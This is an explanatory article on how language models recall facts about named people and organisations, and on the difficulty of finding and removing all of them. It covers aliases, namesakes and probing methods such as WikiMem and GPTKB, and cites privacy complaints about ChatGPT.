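# Finding and changing everything a language model has learned about one named person or organisation

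## How a language model recalls facts about a named person or organisation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training on a very large body of text sets the program's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. The model also learns facts about many people and organisations from this text, such as birthplaces, employers, founders and products. Finding and changing all the facts it has learned about one person or organisation, the *entity*, draws on research into how language models compute their outputs and on much older statistical methods for matching records.

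People already ask AI companies to make such changes. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked OpenAI to stop its chatbot ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint that followed, reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that this was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that OpenAI could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

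In a customer database, Schrems's date of birth is stored in one cell of one row, and a clerk can correct the cell or delete the row. A language model instead calculates the date using its whole network, so it has no separate entry to correct or delete. The same weights also produce everyone else's date of birth and grammatical English.

Changing what the chatbot displays is easier. OpenAI accepts requests from anyone, with or without an account, to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses, and a filter on the responses could satisfy such a request without changing any of the model's weights. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information. noyb (2025), a digital-rights group in Vienna, complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said was convicted of murdering two of his sons. The chatbot later stopped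 telling the story. According to heise online, noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT's new access to web search and suspected that the data behind the falsehood was still in the training material.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a name may take several, and small differences in spelling change how it is split. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "Hawaii", which Llama-2-7b (an open model with seven billion weights) splits into two tokens when it is capitalised and four when it is not.

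Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b. This vector is the *hidden state* at that token's position, and it passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the same model. Every layer adds two things to it:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is therefore a running total. *Attention* is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and each adds to the current position a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. If a sentence opens with a company's name, the network therefore computes the hidden states at the name without using the words that follow. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) handles each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the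 final position into probabilities for the next token.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

Most later work on stored facts starts from a reading of the MLP by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These blocks account for about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Without its bias terms, the block computes

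FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

where x is the incoming hidden state, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row kᵢ of K is a *key*. The product x · kᵢ is large when the hidden state contains the pattern to which that key responds, and its size determines how much of the matching *value*, vᵢ, goes into the output. One key and its value make up one neuron.

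To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the top layer, for example, responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the next token in its key's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance (0.0004%). In the lower layers, the two almost never matched.

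A layer's output is a blend of many memories. The paper's measurements are evidence against reading "key-value memory" as a table with one fact per row. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. Deleting one value vector therefore removes a small part of many outputs.

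### One prompt, from the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model gets from a name to a fact. The experiments used GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), each with about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

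The network first has to combine the pieces of a name. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, arrives as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". In the early layers, attention carries information from the first pieces to the last one, where the hidden state comes to represent the whole name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports a sign of this in two Llama models, where information about the separate tokens fades in the early layers at the last token of a name. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied the mechanism by splitting ordinary one-token English words in two. They then copied internal signals from a split that the model had reassembled well to one that it had not. In Llama-2-7b, much of the reassembly happened in a single early layer, where attention sent a weak signal from the first piece and the MLP combined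 it with the second. When they turned the MLP's output up or down, the result changed smoothly. They argue that this rules out retrieval of a discrete stored entry at this step.

A model can also fail to reassemble a word from its tokens. Llama-2-7b continued sensibly after "ad-vanced", but after "advance-d" it behaved as if the "d" had started a new word. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Their method compares each word with a one-token version of it, which excludes most personal names, so it is still unknown how often models fail to reassemble rare surnames in this way.

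Once the model has combined the tokens of a name, the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers add attributes to the hidden state at the name's last token. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting that state into its 50 most probable tokens and calculating the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "retired". The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers, whereas the average of the starting vectors of a name's tokens gave about 4% in GPT-2. Setting ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Words that come after the name, such as "is owned by", cannot affect this step, so the network adds many attributes regardless of which one the prompt goes on to request. This is the best reason to think that an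 entity, and not just a single fact, could be a workable target for a change.

The model still has to move the answer to the end of the prompt. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position first, and information from the name follows in higher layers. Blocking the final position's attention to the name in those layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention block. It had ranked only about 1,000th in the hidden state at the name, so attention was selecting it from the other information held there. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the link between name and answer was visible in the weights of an attention head. Editing only the MLPs may therefore leave part of the fact in the model.

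### Confirmations and revisions

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe this sequence as the standard account. Its outline has also held up in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again traced recall mainly to the tokens of the name, where the early MLP blocks depended on what the first attention block had added.

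The division of labour between MLP and attention is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, used causal tracing, which scrambles the name and then restores one internal state at a time to see which brings the answer back. Their results for GPT and Llama models fitted the early-MLP account, but in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more. In one check, however, severing those attention layers at first made little difference, and the effect appeared only when they zeroed the outputs altogether. The finding also fits poorly with Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, whose clearest evidence for *entity cells*, single neurons that respond to one entity across different prompts, comes from the MLP blocks of a Qwen model.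 The two studies used different model sizes and methods, so both could be right.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) further revised this account in *Summing Up The Facts*. They found four mechanisms in Pythia-2.8b whose combined contributions give the correct answer the highest score. Some attention heads fetch an attribute of the subject regardless of the question. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still raises the score of "basketball". Others raise the scores of countries in general, whoever the subject is. Disabling one contributor lowers the correct answer's score, but the rest may be enough to keep it the highest.

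Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) show in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that a model can often recall the same fact through more than one set of layers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they searched for a set of layers that was enough to process the name, but would not be enough if any layer were removed. The layers outside the set received hidden states from a prompt about someone else (Bill Gates, in this example). Nearly every fact needed several layers, and a third of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer in between. For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough.

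Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use these backup paths in ordinary runs or whether the paths are left over from training. Even a path that is normally unused might carry the fact after an edit has blocked the main one.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) questions whether the MLP stores facts at all. In a one-layer transformer that had memorised random facts, the vectors of the subject tokens held the attributes, and the MLP only selected among them. Real facts are not random and real models have many layers, so for now the result is more a reason to doubt the theory than evidence of how deployed systems work. Nearly all of the evidence in this section is also limited by scale. Most of the models studied have between one and eight billion weights, all open to inspection, and outsiders cannot run the same interventions on the leading commercial models.

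### What "everything" can mean

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what a method must remove, called the *forget set*. Each entity e has a set of facts K(e), which is a subset of the training data D (this K is unrelated to the key matrix K). The forget set is the union of K(e) over all the entities to be forgotten, and the model should keep the rest of D. In the paper's example, the set K(Jackie Chan) for the actor Jackie Chan includes (Jackie Chan, born in, Hong Kong), a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object.

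In practice this definition has to be loosened, because outsiders seldom have D and the date of birth that Schrems complained about was wrong. For a request like his, K(e) has to cover whatever the model associates with the entity, true or false, whether or not any document contained it. Some triples belong to two entities, so deleting (Beats Music, owned by, Apple) for one company also deletes it for the other.

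Some facts do not fit into three slots because they depend on a date. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", for example, could be completed with Real Madrid or Juventus, depending on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) therefore adds a fourth slot for the date. In four open models with seven to eight billion weights, the year influenced the answer along two routes, one through the hidden state at the name and one directly to the end of the prompt. Most queries used both. A forget set that lists only a person's current employer could leave all the earlier ones in place.

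Even when K(e) is settled, a promise to remove "everything" is ambiguous. It may mean removing the facts themselves, which are the triples in K(e), or changing the neurons, attention heads and backup layers that hold them. It may also cover every name that leads to the facts, since a model that no longer connects "Jackie Chan" with Hong Kong might still connect the city with his birth name, Chan Kong-sang. Or it may extend to conclusions that follow from the facts, such as the continent where Chan was born, which a model could give without ever stating the city. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in another. For example, a model that gives only blank answers under the main name may still answer under an alias.

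*Model editing* makes a small, targeted change to the weights to alter specific facts in the model's answers, such as correcting a wrong date of birth. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the material. Han and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing, in which the new answer is "Unknown" or something like it. That lets them reuse editing methods, but the edited model may not behave as if it had never learned the material. A model that had never come across Jackie Chan would handle the name like any other unfamiliar name, quite possibly by guessing, rather than replying "Unknown" to this name in particular. They add that most unlearning methods work on a list of particular facts or wordings, whereas entity-level unlearning has to remove all of K(e) however the question is phrased. Blocking prompts, which OpenAI said it could do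 for Schrems, is neither editing nor unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Any search for K(e) can produce missed matches and false matches. A *missed match* leaves out an item that belongs to the entity, such as a fact that appears only under a company's old name. A *false match* includes an item that belongs to something else, such as the birthplace of a *namesake* (a different entity with the same name). Record linkage, the statistics of deciding which records refer to the same person, provides error rates for both.

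## Settling which names belong to the entity

A search for facts about an entity in a model has to begin with names, because prompts and training documents mostly identify the entity by name. An entity can have many names, which is called *variability*. For example, "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. Variability mainly causes missed matches, since a search can easily leave out an *alias* (any other name, spelling, abbreviation, translation or title for the same entity). Different entities can also share a name, which is called *ambiguity* and mainly causes false matches with namesakes. For example, "Obama" may mean Barack or Michelle.

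Both problems are large in a recent commercial model. For *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) spent 70 days and about $7,000 collecting facts from GPT-5.1, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to each entity that the answers mentioned. The answers contained 2.3 million labels for 1.6 million entities. The United States alone had 128 aliases. There were also 131,990 entities that shared 41,275 labels, including 309 entities labelled "Faculty of Law". When the researchers treated every distinct label as a separate entity, their database gave the Eurozone 365 members. Sorting out the names reduced that to 30, still more than the true 21, partly because the database sometimes listed a country and its government separately.

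### Measuring ambiguity and variability

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, defined a measure for each problem and then tested how well the hidden states of five models keep entities apart. For ambiguity, they took every use of a name in a collection of labelled text and calculated the share pᵢ that referred to each bearer i. The ambiguity of the name is the entropy of those shares:

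H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The entropy H of a name's uses is zero when the name has a single bearer, and rises as the uses spread more evenly over several. In one dataset, "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the Ohio River 12 times, so H is about 0.22 using natural logarithms. "Oxford" meant the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, so H is about 1.20.

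Variability is a property of the entity. It uses the Levenshtein distance L, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another:

D = the average, over all pairs of the entity's names, of L(a, b) / (length of the longer name)

"Emmy" and "Emmys" are one edit apart, so this pair contributes 1/5, or 0.2. "Emmy" and "Emmy Awards" contribute 7/11, or about 0.64. D depends only on spelling, so a low value doesn't guarantee that two strings refer to the same entity.

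Sakata and colleagues ran about 160,000 English sentences, with mentions of 7,877 entities, through GPT-2, Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion weights), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They entered every sentence twice and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each mention in the second copy, so that it could also reflect the words after the name. They also compressed each state to 20 numbers, because in thousands of dimensions even random vectors score almost perfectly on their test.

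To group the mentions, they averaged the states of each entity's mentions to find its centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. They scored the resulting clusters in two ways:

- *Purity* is the share of a cluster's mentions that belong to its most common entity. It corresponds to precision, and false matches lower it.
- *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in that entity's own cluster. It corresponds to recall, and missed matches lower it.

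Suppose the cluster around Joe Biden's centre holds ten mentions, eight of them his, and the text mentions him sixteen times in all. Purity is 0.8 and inverse purity is 0.5. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is about 0.62.

Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against ambiguity and against variability, and measured the area under each curve, where 1 is perfect. The models' best layers scored 0.8 to 0.9 under ambiguity and 0.66 to about 0.8 under variability. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the ambiguity test scores each name and the variability test scores each entity.

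The separation develops as a sentence passes through the network. At layer 0 of Llama-2 7B, before any processing, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together. By layer 8 they had formed separate groups, and the score for all ambiguous names had risen from 0.38 to 0.87. The variability score rose from 0.29 to 0.82 over the same layers but fell to 0.64 by the last layer, perhaps because the later layers help predict the next word. It is therefore better to check in the early layers whether two names lead to the same representation. Some of the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found also respond to several aliases of one entity.

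All five models did much worse once D passed 0.8. Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball club that once played as Taugrés, scored only about 0.5 in Llama-2 7B. The two names are spelled too differently to suggest a connection, so the model has to learn the link from text that uses both.

The overall scores probably overstate how well the models recognise entities. The compression to 20 numbers used the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities, so the scores show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, scored 0.61 under variability, close to GPT-2's 0.66. Some of what looks like recognising an entity may therefore just be recognising similar spellings.

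### The same question under another name

A model's answers can also depend on which of an entity's names the prompt uses. Sakata and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in", filling in the various names of 40 organisations. The model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934, for instance, but the "Red Crescent" to 1919. The most common answer accounted for an average of 71% of responses for the 20 organisations whose own names were similar to each other, but only 39% for the 20 whose names were very different.

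In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models. Most were open, and the open ones had at most 32 billion weights. They asked about each of 14,672 facts under the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and under names that redirect to it, keeping the rest of the question the same. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

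Aliases that changed only punctuation, capitals or accents made the least difference, misspellings and other common errors usually made more, and alternative names and abbreviations made the most. Initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially unreliable. Larger models within a family tended to be more consistent. GPT-4o-mini, the one commercial model in the test, was inconsistent.

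A model sometimes answers a question about a person correctly only when the question uses an alias instead of the main name. Pythia-12B named the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", his nickname. In a pilot with the same model, Nishida and colleagues compared 14,489 pairs of questions, and in 23.7% of them the model answered only one of the two correctly. In 608 pairs, it was correct only when the question used a redirect, an alternative name that leads to the article. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since "soccer" is a likely answer for a Spanish nickname, but a search that used only article titles would have missed all of them.

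In the models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on how often the data mentioned the entity under any name, even after they controlled for the frequency of the name used in the question. Someone who changes a fact under one name therefore cannot assume that the change will affect the other names, or that it won't, which is why some tests of model editing include a subject-aliasing score.

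### Names with more than one bearer

Many organisations share a name with their founder, so a request about one easily brings in the other. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on 49 names shared by a company and something else, such as Ford, Disney and Boeing. They first confirmed that every model could describe both the company and its namesake. Then they asked for a property that fits only one of the two, such as a date of birth or a founding year, and checked which one the answer was about, correct or not.

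Given only the name, the models chose the right entity 80% of the time. Adding the entity's type, as in "company Apple", raised this to 90.5%. The errors mostly favoured the better-known entity. With the name alone, accuracy was 85.4% for the reading that a model preferred and 74.5% for the other. Ambiguity can also cause missed matches. When prompted for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a company. A tester might conclude from this reply that the model had no information about William Boeing, although the earlier check had shown that it did.

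Asking the model to confirm its own answer does not settle which names belong to the entity. Sedova and colleagues fed each model's answers back to it, and no model confirmed all of its own. GPT-3.5, for example, answered no when asked whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that same date as the correct one.

A model can also merge two namesakes into one person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other entities. They had five models write a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. The biography still scored 100% on a standard measure of factuality that evaluates each statement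 separately, because every statement is true of some Dick Hanley.

Chiang and Lee's alternative score first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against a single person's article. In human ratings, this lowered Llama-2-13b-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. These 2023 models were working from supplied text, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model mixes up namesakes in its own weights. But the checking problem still applies to current models, because every statement in a list can be true even if the list as a whole describes no real person.

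Context resolves most of these cases. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether two mentions in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, different people shared the same name, such as two recorded as Oghul Qaimish. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 decisions right. With a description drawn from the source of each mention, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other, though five pairs is a small sample. Names could also mislead a model that had descriptions. Qwen3-8B correctly told ten pairs apart from the descriptions, but wrongly merged them when it also saw the names.

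Hu and colleagues applied the same principle in their database by storing a short description with every entity. For example, GPT-5.1 listed "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A second model, GPT-5-mini, compared this fact with the description of the existing Munich, the capital of Bavaria, and the system created a new entry for the film. In a manual check, 98 of 100 merges under the same label were correct, as were all 100 decisions to keep two entities with the same label separate. Merges between different labels were less accurate, with nine of 100 attaching the alias to the wrong entity.

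### Building the alias list

For a well-known entity, much of the list already exists. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, stores a default label and a set of aliases for each entity. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found no earlier benchmark that had analysed aliases of the subject. Wikipedia's redirects are more useful as a checklist because many are categorised. Nishida and colleagues used 33 categories, including birth names, married names, pseudonyms, initialisms and misspellings. For other languages, Chen and Zhang point to ParaNames, a collection of about 140 million names for 16.8 million entities in more than 400 languages. Private individuals like Arve Hjalmar Holmen may appear in none of these sources, so the list has to come mostly from whoever makes the request.

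Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, has names of every kind that such a list needs to cover:

| Kind of name | Example | Main risk | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Angela Merkel | Missed match | Safe in itself, but a search that stops here misses every other form |
| Surname | Merkel | False match | Max Merkel was a football coach, and Merkel cells in the skin take their name from an anatomist |
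| Initials | A. M. | False match | Many other people have them, and they also mean "morning" |
| Former name | Angela Kasner | Missed match | Text about her youth may use only her birth name |
| Misspelling | Angela Merkle | Missed match | A search for the correct spelling skips it |
| Other scripts | Ангела Меркель, 默克尔, 梅克爾 | Missed match | Mainland China and Taiwan even write her surname with different characters |
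| Office held | the German chancellor | False match | Other people held the office before 2005 and after 2021 |
| Description without a name | the physicist who led Germany for sixteen years | Missed match | A search for names has nothing to find |

Several of these names can also match text about other people or things. The misspelling, when shortened to "Merkle", is also the surname of the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Leaving out the office avoids false matches but misses every passage that calls her only "the chancellor". A better solution is to attach a condition to each risky entry, as Hu and colleagues attach descriptions. "The German chancellor" could count only when the passage concerns the years from 2005 to 2021, and "Merkel" only when it concerns politics or her life. Even the feminine German title, *Bundeskanzlerin*, needs a condition, since Brigitte Bierlein held the equivalent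 office in Austria in 2019. Descriptions are the hardest to list because there is no end to them, and finding the knowledge they retrieve requires probes that omit the name.

Converting a name to another script causes different errors depending on the direction. Writing a German name in Chinese characters mainly leads to missed matches, whereas writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet leads to false matches, because many different names end up with the same spelling. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes a "Wang" in publication databases who appeared to write 11 papers a day because the system had merged hundreds of researchers. When the study's own method worked from the Chinese characters, it merged no two different authors. The list for a Chinese entity should therefore include the name in its original script, which is the more precise form.

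Some aliases will be missing from every reference work. A language model can look for them by scanning documents for names, but Pham, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026) that such scans overlook unusual names. They placed about 12,000 real names in two-sentence texts. Each name differed by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, as the surname "Adomite" does from the mineral adamite. Twelve models missed roughly 20% to 40% of these names on average, while most of them recognised nearly all of a set of popular American first names. GPT-5 found 87% of the names that resembled places but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. A model could also recognise a name in one text and miss it in another.

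The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong, so the miss rate in ordinary documents is probably lower. Newer models generally did better. Adding one example of an odd-looking surname to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate from 78% to 95%, though the example closely resembled the test items. An ordinary text search avoids the problem for names already on the list, because it can match "Adomite" without classifying it as a person's name.

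A scan also turns up doubtful candidates, and models are unreliable at judging these too. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) had two Claude models judge whether each of 372 pairs of author names in transport research referred to the same person, given paper titles, journals and shared co-authors as evidence. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Both were confident of a match in seven cases, but one of those pairs, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, was two different people who had worked with the same research group. Relatives and colleagues share much of their context, so the evidence that distinguishes most namesakes can fail to distinguish them. A person should therefore review the doubtful cases.

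Before using the rules for accepting a name, the reviewer can test them on known namesakes. *Namesakes* (2021) provides 58,862 hand-labelled mentions of 4,148 entities and their namesakes, taken from Wikipedia and news articles. If the reviewer wrongly accepts an alias, every fact that the model gives under that name enters the forget set, and a later edit could damage what the model has learned about somebody else. The reviewer can keep doubtful names on a separate list and record which facts came only from each one, so that those facts are easy to remove if the name turns out to belong to a namesake.

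## Listing the facts the model associates with the entity

A complete alias list gives the names to ask the model about, but not the questions to ask. Search engines don't have this problem because the person requesting a removal lists the web addresses to remove from the results. Google receives an average of 47,000 of these requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals (Staufer, 2025, *What Should LLMs Forget?*). A language model has no addresses to remove, so somebody has to find out by experiment which facts it associates with the entity.

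One way to list the facts is to take them from an outside source such as Wikidata and check which ones the model has learned. Another is to ask the model about the entity and collect the answers. Checking against a source is systematic, but it finds only what the source contains. Asking the model can also reveal false statements, such as the wrong date of birth that Schrems complained about, but it misses anything the answers leave out.

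### Checking the model against an outside source

Staufer's method, WikiMem, turns Wikidata into a set of tests in five steps:

1. Choose the properties. Staufer kept those that Wikidata records for at least 100 people and whose values fit into a sentence. This left 243, from occupation and spouse to blood type and "convicted of".
2. Write the sentences. Each property has one plain sentence, with gaps for the person and the value, and ten paraphrases. One language model wrote 50 rewrites of each sentence, and a second picked the ten that best combined the same meaning with different wording.
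3. Collect false values. For each property, Staufer drew 100 values at random from other people's entries, such as "nurse" and "carpenter" for occupation.
4. Put the true value and the false ones into each sentence in turn, and score them by how probable the model finds the result.
5. Count the test as passed if a true value comes first.

The score starts from the negative log-likelihood, NLL(h, v), of the sentence about person h with value v. This is the sum of −log p over all the tokens in the sentence, where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A lower NLL means a more probable sentence. Ranking the values by NLL alone would favour common ones, since "actor" is a likelier word than "logician" after almost any name. WikiMem therefore uses

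s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average over h̃ of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

where h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and h̃ runs over names that look similar to the real one. For Jane Doe, these include "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". The first bracket measures how much the person's name raises the probability of the value. The second measures how much a similar name raises it, and subtracting this removes what the model could guess from the look of the name. A Polish surname, for instance, makes "Warsaw" a likelier birthplace whether or not the model has learned anything about its bearer.

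Staufer set α to 1. The two terms with the generic subject then cancel, which leaves

s(h, v) = average over h̃ of NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

The score measures how much more probable the sentence becomes when the real name replaces a scrambled one, calculated as the drop in negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose "Jane Doe's profession is nurse" has an NLL of 18 with her name and 19 with the scrambled names, giving a score of 1, while "biologist" has 20 and 24, giving a score of 4. "Nurse" makes the more probable sentence, but "biologist" scores higher because its probability depends more on her name. The correction may be incomplete, since a scrambled Polish surname may no longer be recognisable as Polish.

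### What the WikiMem percentages mean

Staufer tested 15 open models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. The experiment covered only the five most common properties (occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship), so it did not test properties such as blood type or convictions. In Llama 3.1-8B, the average rate was 38.8% for people with a high web presence and 22.4% for the others.

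The paper describes the measure behind these figures, which it calls strict, in two ways. In one, the rate is the share of the eleven wordings in which a true value comes first. In the other, a fact counts only if all eleven succeed. The published figures fit only the first description. Pythia-410M, the smallest model, averaged 4.38% on the 100 lesser-known people, and 31 of them scored zero. If all eleven wordings had to succeed, each person's score would be a multiple of 20%, because there were five properties. The other 69 would then have scored at least 20% each, so the average would have been at least 13.8%.

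The 22.4% therefore means that a fact about a lesser-known person came first in about two and a half of the eleven wordings on average, not that the model had learned 22.4% of the facts. When Staufer counted a fact if at least one wording succeeded, the rate for the well-known people in Llama 3.1-8B rose above 80% for every property.

The lenient count suits a search, because a user needs only one successful question to obtain a fact. It also produces more false matches. A model that ranked 101 values at random would put the true one first about 1% of the time. With eleven independent wordings, it would do so at least once in about 10% of cases. Paraphrases are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. A second test with different false values would remove many of these chance matches.

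Model size does not reliably predict how much a search will find. The rates generally rose with size and then levelled off, and Llama 3.1-70B did slightly worse than the 8B version on lesser-known people (18.7%). Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, had a rate of only 6.9% on them, about half that of a Mistral model with seven billion, and its rate was zero for 46 of the 100 people. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. The strength of the associations, however, kept growing with size. Staufer measured it by how far the true value scored above the highest-scoring false one.

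To distinguish people from their namesakes, Staufer put up to four other facts about the person before the sentence. This made the test less sensitive, and the rates fell in every model. A searcher can still use this version to check doubtful results, but using it alone would miss more matches.

WikiMem's larger limitation is that it relies on Wikidata, which has no entry for most private individuals. It can also miss an association because of wording, for example when the model ranks "mathematician" highest but Wikidata has "logician". The person making the request could supply the values instead. Schrems could enter both his real date of birth and the wrong one, and see whether the model ranks either above 100 other dates. This requires token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, although Staufer points to ways of reconstructing them. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your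 Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) later audited eight models, five through commercial interfaces, and developed a tool for people to check their own names.

### Asking the model itself

The GPT-5.1 database that showed 128 aliases for the United States comes from a line of work called GPTKB. For the first version, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*) crawled GPT-4o-mini in the same way, from one entity to the next, and collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours for $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *GPTKB v1.5*) later spent $14,000 on a collection of similar size from GPT-4.1.

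Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, counted 1.2 million people in the GPT-4.1 collection. When they asked ChatGPT how many individuals it knew, they got no useful answer. They also had another model compare a sample of the triples with web search results. It classified 74.2% of the triples about people as true, 6.5% as plausible and 19.3% as false. The false triples still belong in K(e), because GPT-4.1 associates them with the person.

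A single answer is far from a complete list. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs, the model gave about 21 triples per run and 79 different triples in total. Each of those runs included only about a quarter of the 79, though some of the 79 stated the same fact in different words. Another 32 runs averaged 38 triples each.

Repeating a whole crawl shows the same variation. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran ten crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on each of three narrow topics, with the setting for random variation at zero. The runs on a topic were similar in size, but two runs shared only a third to a half of the entities found by either. On ancient Babylon, the overlap was 0.51 for the best-documented entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. If the same holds for people, the lists will be least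 repeatable for private individuals.

With some models, the crawl also fails to finish, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete. GPT-4.1-mini finished the Babylon crawl with about 11,700 triples. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million when the researchers ended its run after 96 hours, and its entities included the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947.

A model may also state a fact about an entity only when asked about something else. In the GPT-4o-mini collection, 61,000 triples named a company's parent, but only 6,000 had a counterpart listing the company as the parent's subsidiary. A list built only from questions about the parent would miss most of these links. Asking again rarely recovers the missing fact. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPT-4.1 had given from one side only and asked about the other spouse. The model named the right person 9% of the time, gave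 no answer 13% of the time and named someone else the rest of the time. A searcher should therefore also look for triples with the entity as the object.

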